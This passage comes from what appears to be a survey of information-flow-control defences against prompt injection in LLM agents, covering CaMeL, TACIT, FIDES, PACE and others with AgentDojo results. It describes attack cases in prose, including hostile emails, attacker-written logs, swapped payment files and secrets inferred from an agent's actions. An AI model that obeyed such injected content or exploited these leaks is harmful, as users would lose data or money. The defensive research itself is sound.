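*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, acknowledges both leaks and says its own system inherits the first. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's developers called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work.

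TACIT prevents the first leak. The agent's code can test a wrapped balance only inside `map`, and a function passed to `map` cannot send an email or change a variable outside the function.

Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with newer models. With its policies off, it completed 67 percent of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71 percent with MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 37.5 percent with either model and blocked every attack in the runs that finished. With only 16 different tasks, the margin of error is about 27 points, and the researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own system. But they report a similar drop for TypeGuard, another system, from 15 of 21 Slack tasks to eight. TypeGuard's developers noted that many of the tasks require flows "that no secure policy would admit", so a better mechanism would not allow an agent to complete those tasks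 securely.

### FIDES and hidden variables

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels the conversation as well as the data. One part of a label says whether the data is trusted. The other lists who may read it. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then anything that combines x and y has the readers

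R(x) ∩ R(y)

If the user and her accountant may read the income records, and the user and her plumber may read an invoice, only the user may read a summary of both. FIDES allows a message only if every recipient is on the message's list of permitted readers. For actions with consequences, such as a payment, it can also require that no untrusted text influenced the decision.

Under these rules, a single hostile email in the conversation would block most later actions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables. If a user asks the agent to check her email and schedule any meeting that someone requests, it can work like this:

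1. The agent reads the emails, but the planning model sees only a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0`.
2. The planning model asks a separate model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request. The answer must be yes or no.
3. The planning model looks at the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the separate model copies the details into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

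The answer in step 3 came from untrusted text, but a policy can accept it because one bit is too small to hold an instruction. A hostile email can still cause a false meeting. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo test because few of its tasks needed them.

FIDES limits direct copying of secrets, but an observer could still infer some of them from the agent's actions. If an agent sends one message when a medical test is positive and a different message when it is negative, someone who sees the message learns the result. Costa and colleagues considered a rule against this too restrictive, because it would prevent the agent from calling almost any publicly visible tool after reading a secret.

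With GPT-4o, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and none on FIDES with its policies on. AgentDojo's own scoring gave FIDES three failures, which they judged to be scoring errors. The share of tasks completed without an attack fell considerably:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
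| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables lets the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise prevent, except in travel, where GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks.

The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. Their labels therefore covered every attack in the test, which is an advantage a company would not have.

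### Checks just before a tool runs

Two later systems do not change the agent's design but examine each tool call just before it runs. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two checks. The first graphs how data has moved during the task and looks for a path from a secret or an untrusted source to a harmful effect. If it finds one, it blocks the call or removes the part that completes the path. The second compares the call's effects with a grant, derived from the user's request, that limits resources, arguments, budget and time. Text from the model cannot widen this grant.

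Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with models from three families. PACE had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. It reduced the agents' usefulness by at most three percentage points, much less than FIDES or CaMeL did.

However, the proof does not cover the version they tested, which can restore a call that the first check blocked or repair a call without checking it again. The proof also covers only the paths in the graph. PACE finds copies of a secret by looking for known encodings, so it can miss a paraphrase or translation, which a model can easily produce. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that most of the gain in security came from the check against the user's grant.

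Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, concentrates on what untrusted text may cause. Suppose a programming agent reads an error log that an attacker can write to. The log may supply the name of the file that failed, but it must not choose the tool, mark a change as approved or trigger a second attempt. A gate therefore checks three things against one exact description of the action:

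- each protected field has a value that trusted information or a narrow exception authorizes;
- the effect, such as the precise change to a file, is one that the policy allows;
- a single-use capability permits the action to happen now.

Santos-Grueiro recorded no unauthorized action in 400 programming trials, and the task was safely completed in 231 of them (58 percent). He also ran 720 trials on AgentDojo. The design would stop a hostile log from determining who receives a message. It would help much less against the salary leak, because the plumber is an authorized recipient and the gate treats the body of a message mainly as text to copy.

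### How much AgentDojo can show

AgentDojo scores count both attacks that a system's checks stopped and attacks that were unlikely to work anyway. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 banking attacks and found that 97 required a tool call or file that a program written for the user's task would not include. For example, if the user asks for a summary of her transactions, the program has no step that sends money. A planning model that never reads untrusted text stops most such attacks without any labels.

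*APPA* (2026), which describes another label system, leaves AgentDojo out of its tests because leading models already resist the benchmark's standard attacks without a defence. That resistance depends on the model and the setup, since Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that attacks succeeded 33 percent of the time against an unprotected GPT-5.4.

Labels also fail when the user delegates the decision to a document. Attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues' language lets a program declare an untrusted value acceptable, and the agent's program had done so because it could not complete the task otherwise. Removing this option stopped the attack, but it also made legitimate tasks of the same kind fail.

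### Object capabilities or labels

TACIT is the only one of these systems that relies on object capabilities in the strict sense. A KeyKOS factory checked which capabilities a program would start with before the user gave it her records. TACIT's compiler makes the same check on a single function, usually in less than a second. Confining a small piece of code this way is a success for object-capability security.

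But the wrapper is a label that marks the secret and everything the agent's code derives from it, which capabilities alone do not do. In one version of the design, whoever holds a particular capability can open the wrapper. HiStar worked in much the same way, marking data and granting an exclusive right to remove the mark.

TACIT, CaMeL and FIDES therefore support the case for using labels to control data. All three label secrets, because the system has to record that a summary came from the income records. Object capabilities are more useful for making the labels hard to evade, as the leak through code that doesn't run shows.

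CaMeL and FIDES label data with its permitted readers, so they can also allow it to be sent to some people but not others, which TACIT's basic wrapper cannot do. To let an agent mail a wrapped summary to the accountant, a TACIT developer would have to add a trusted operation that accepts wrapped text and sends it only to him. This is manageable for one accountant but laborious for a company where every document has its own list of readers.

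Labels can make an agent less useful, but dividing the work among several agents can reduce this loss. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares arrangements of agents and tools and finds that giving the sensitive tools to a few specific agents can help. If only one agent reads the income records and a different agent writes to the plumber, the labels on the records don't restrict the second agent.
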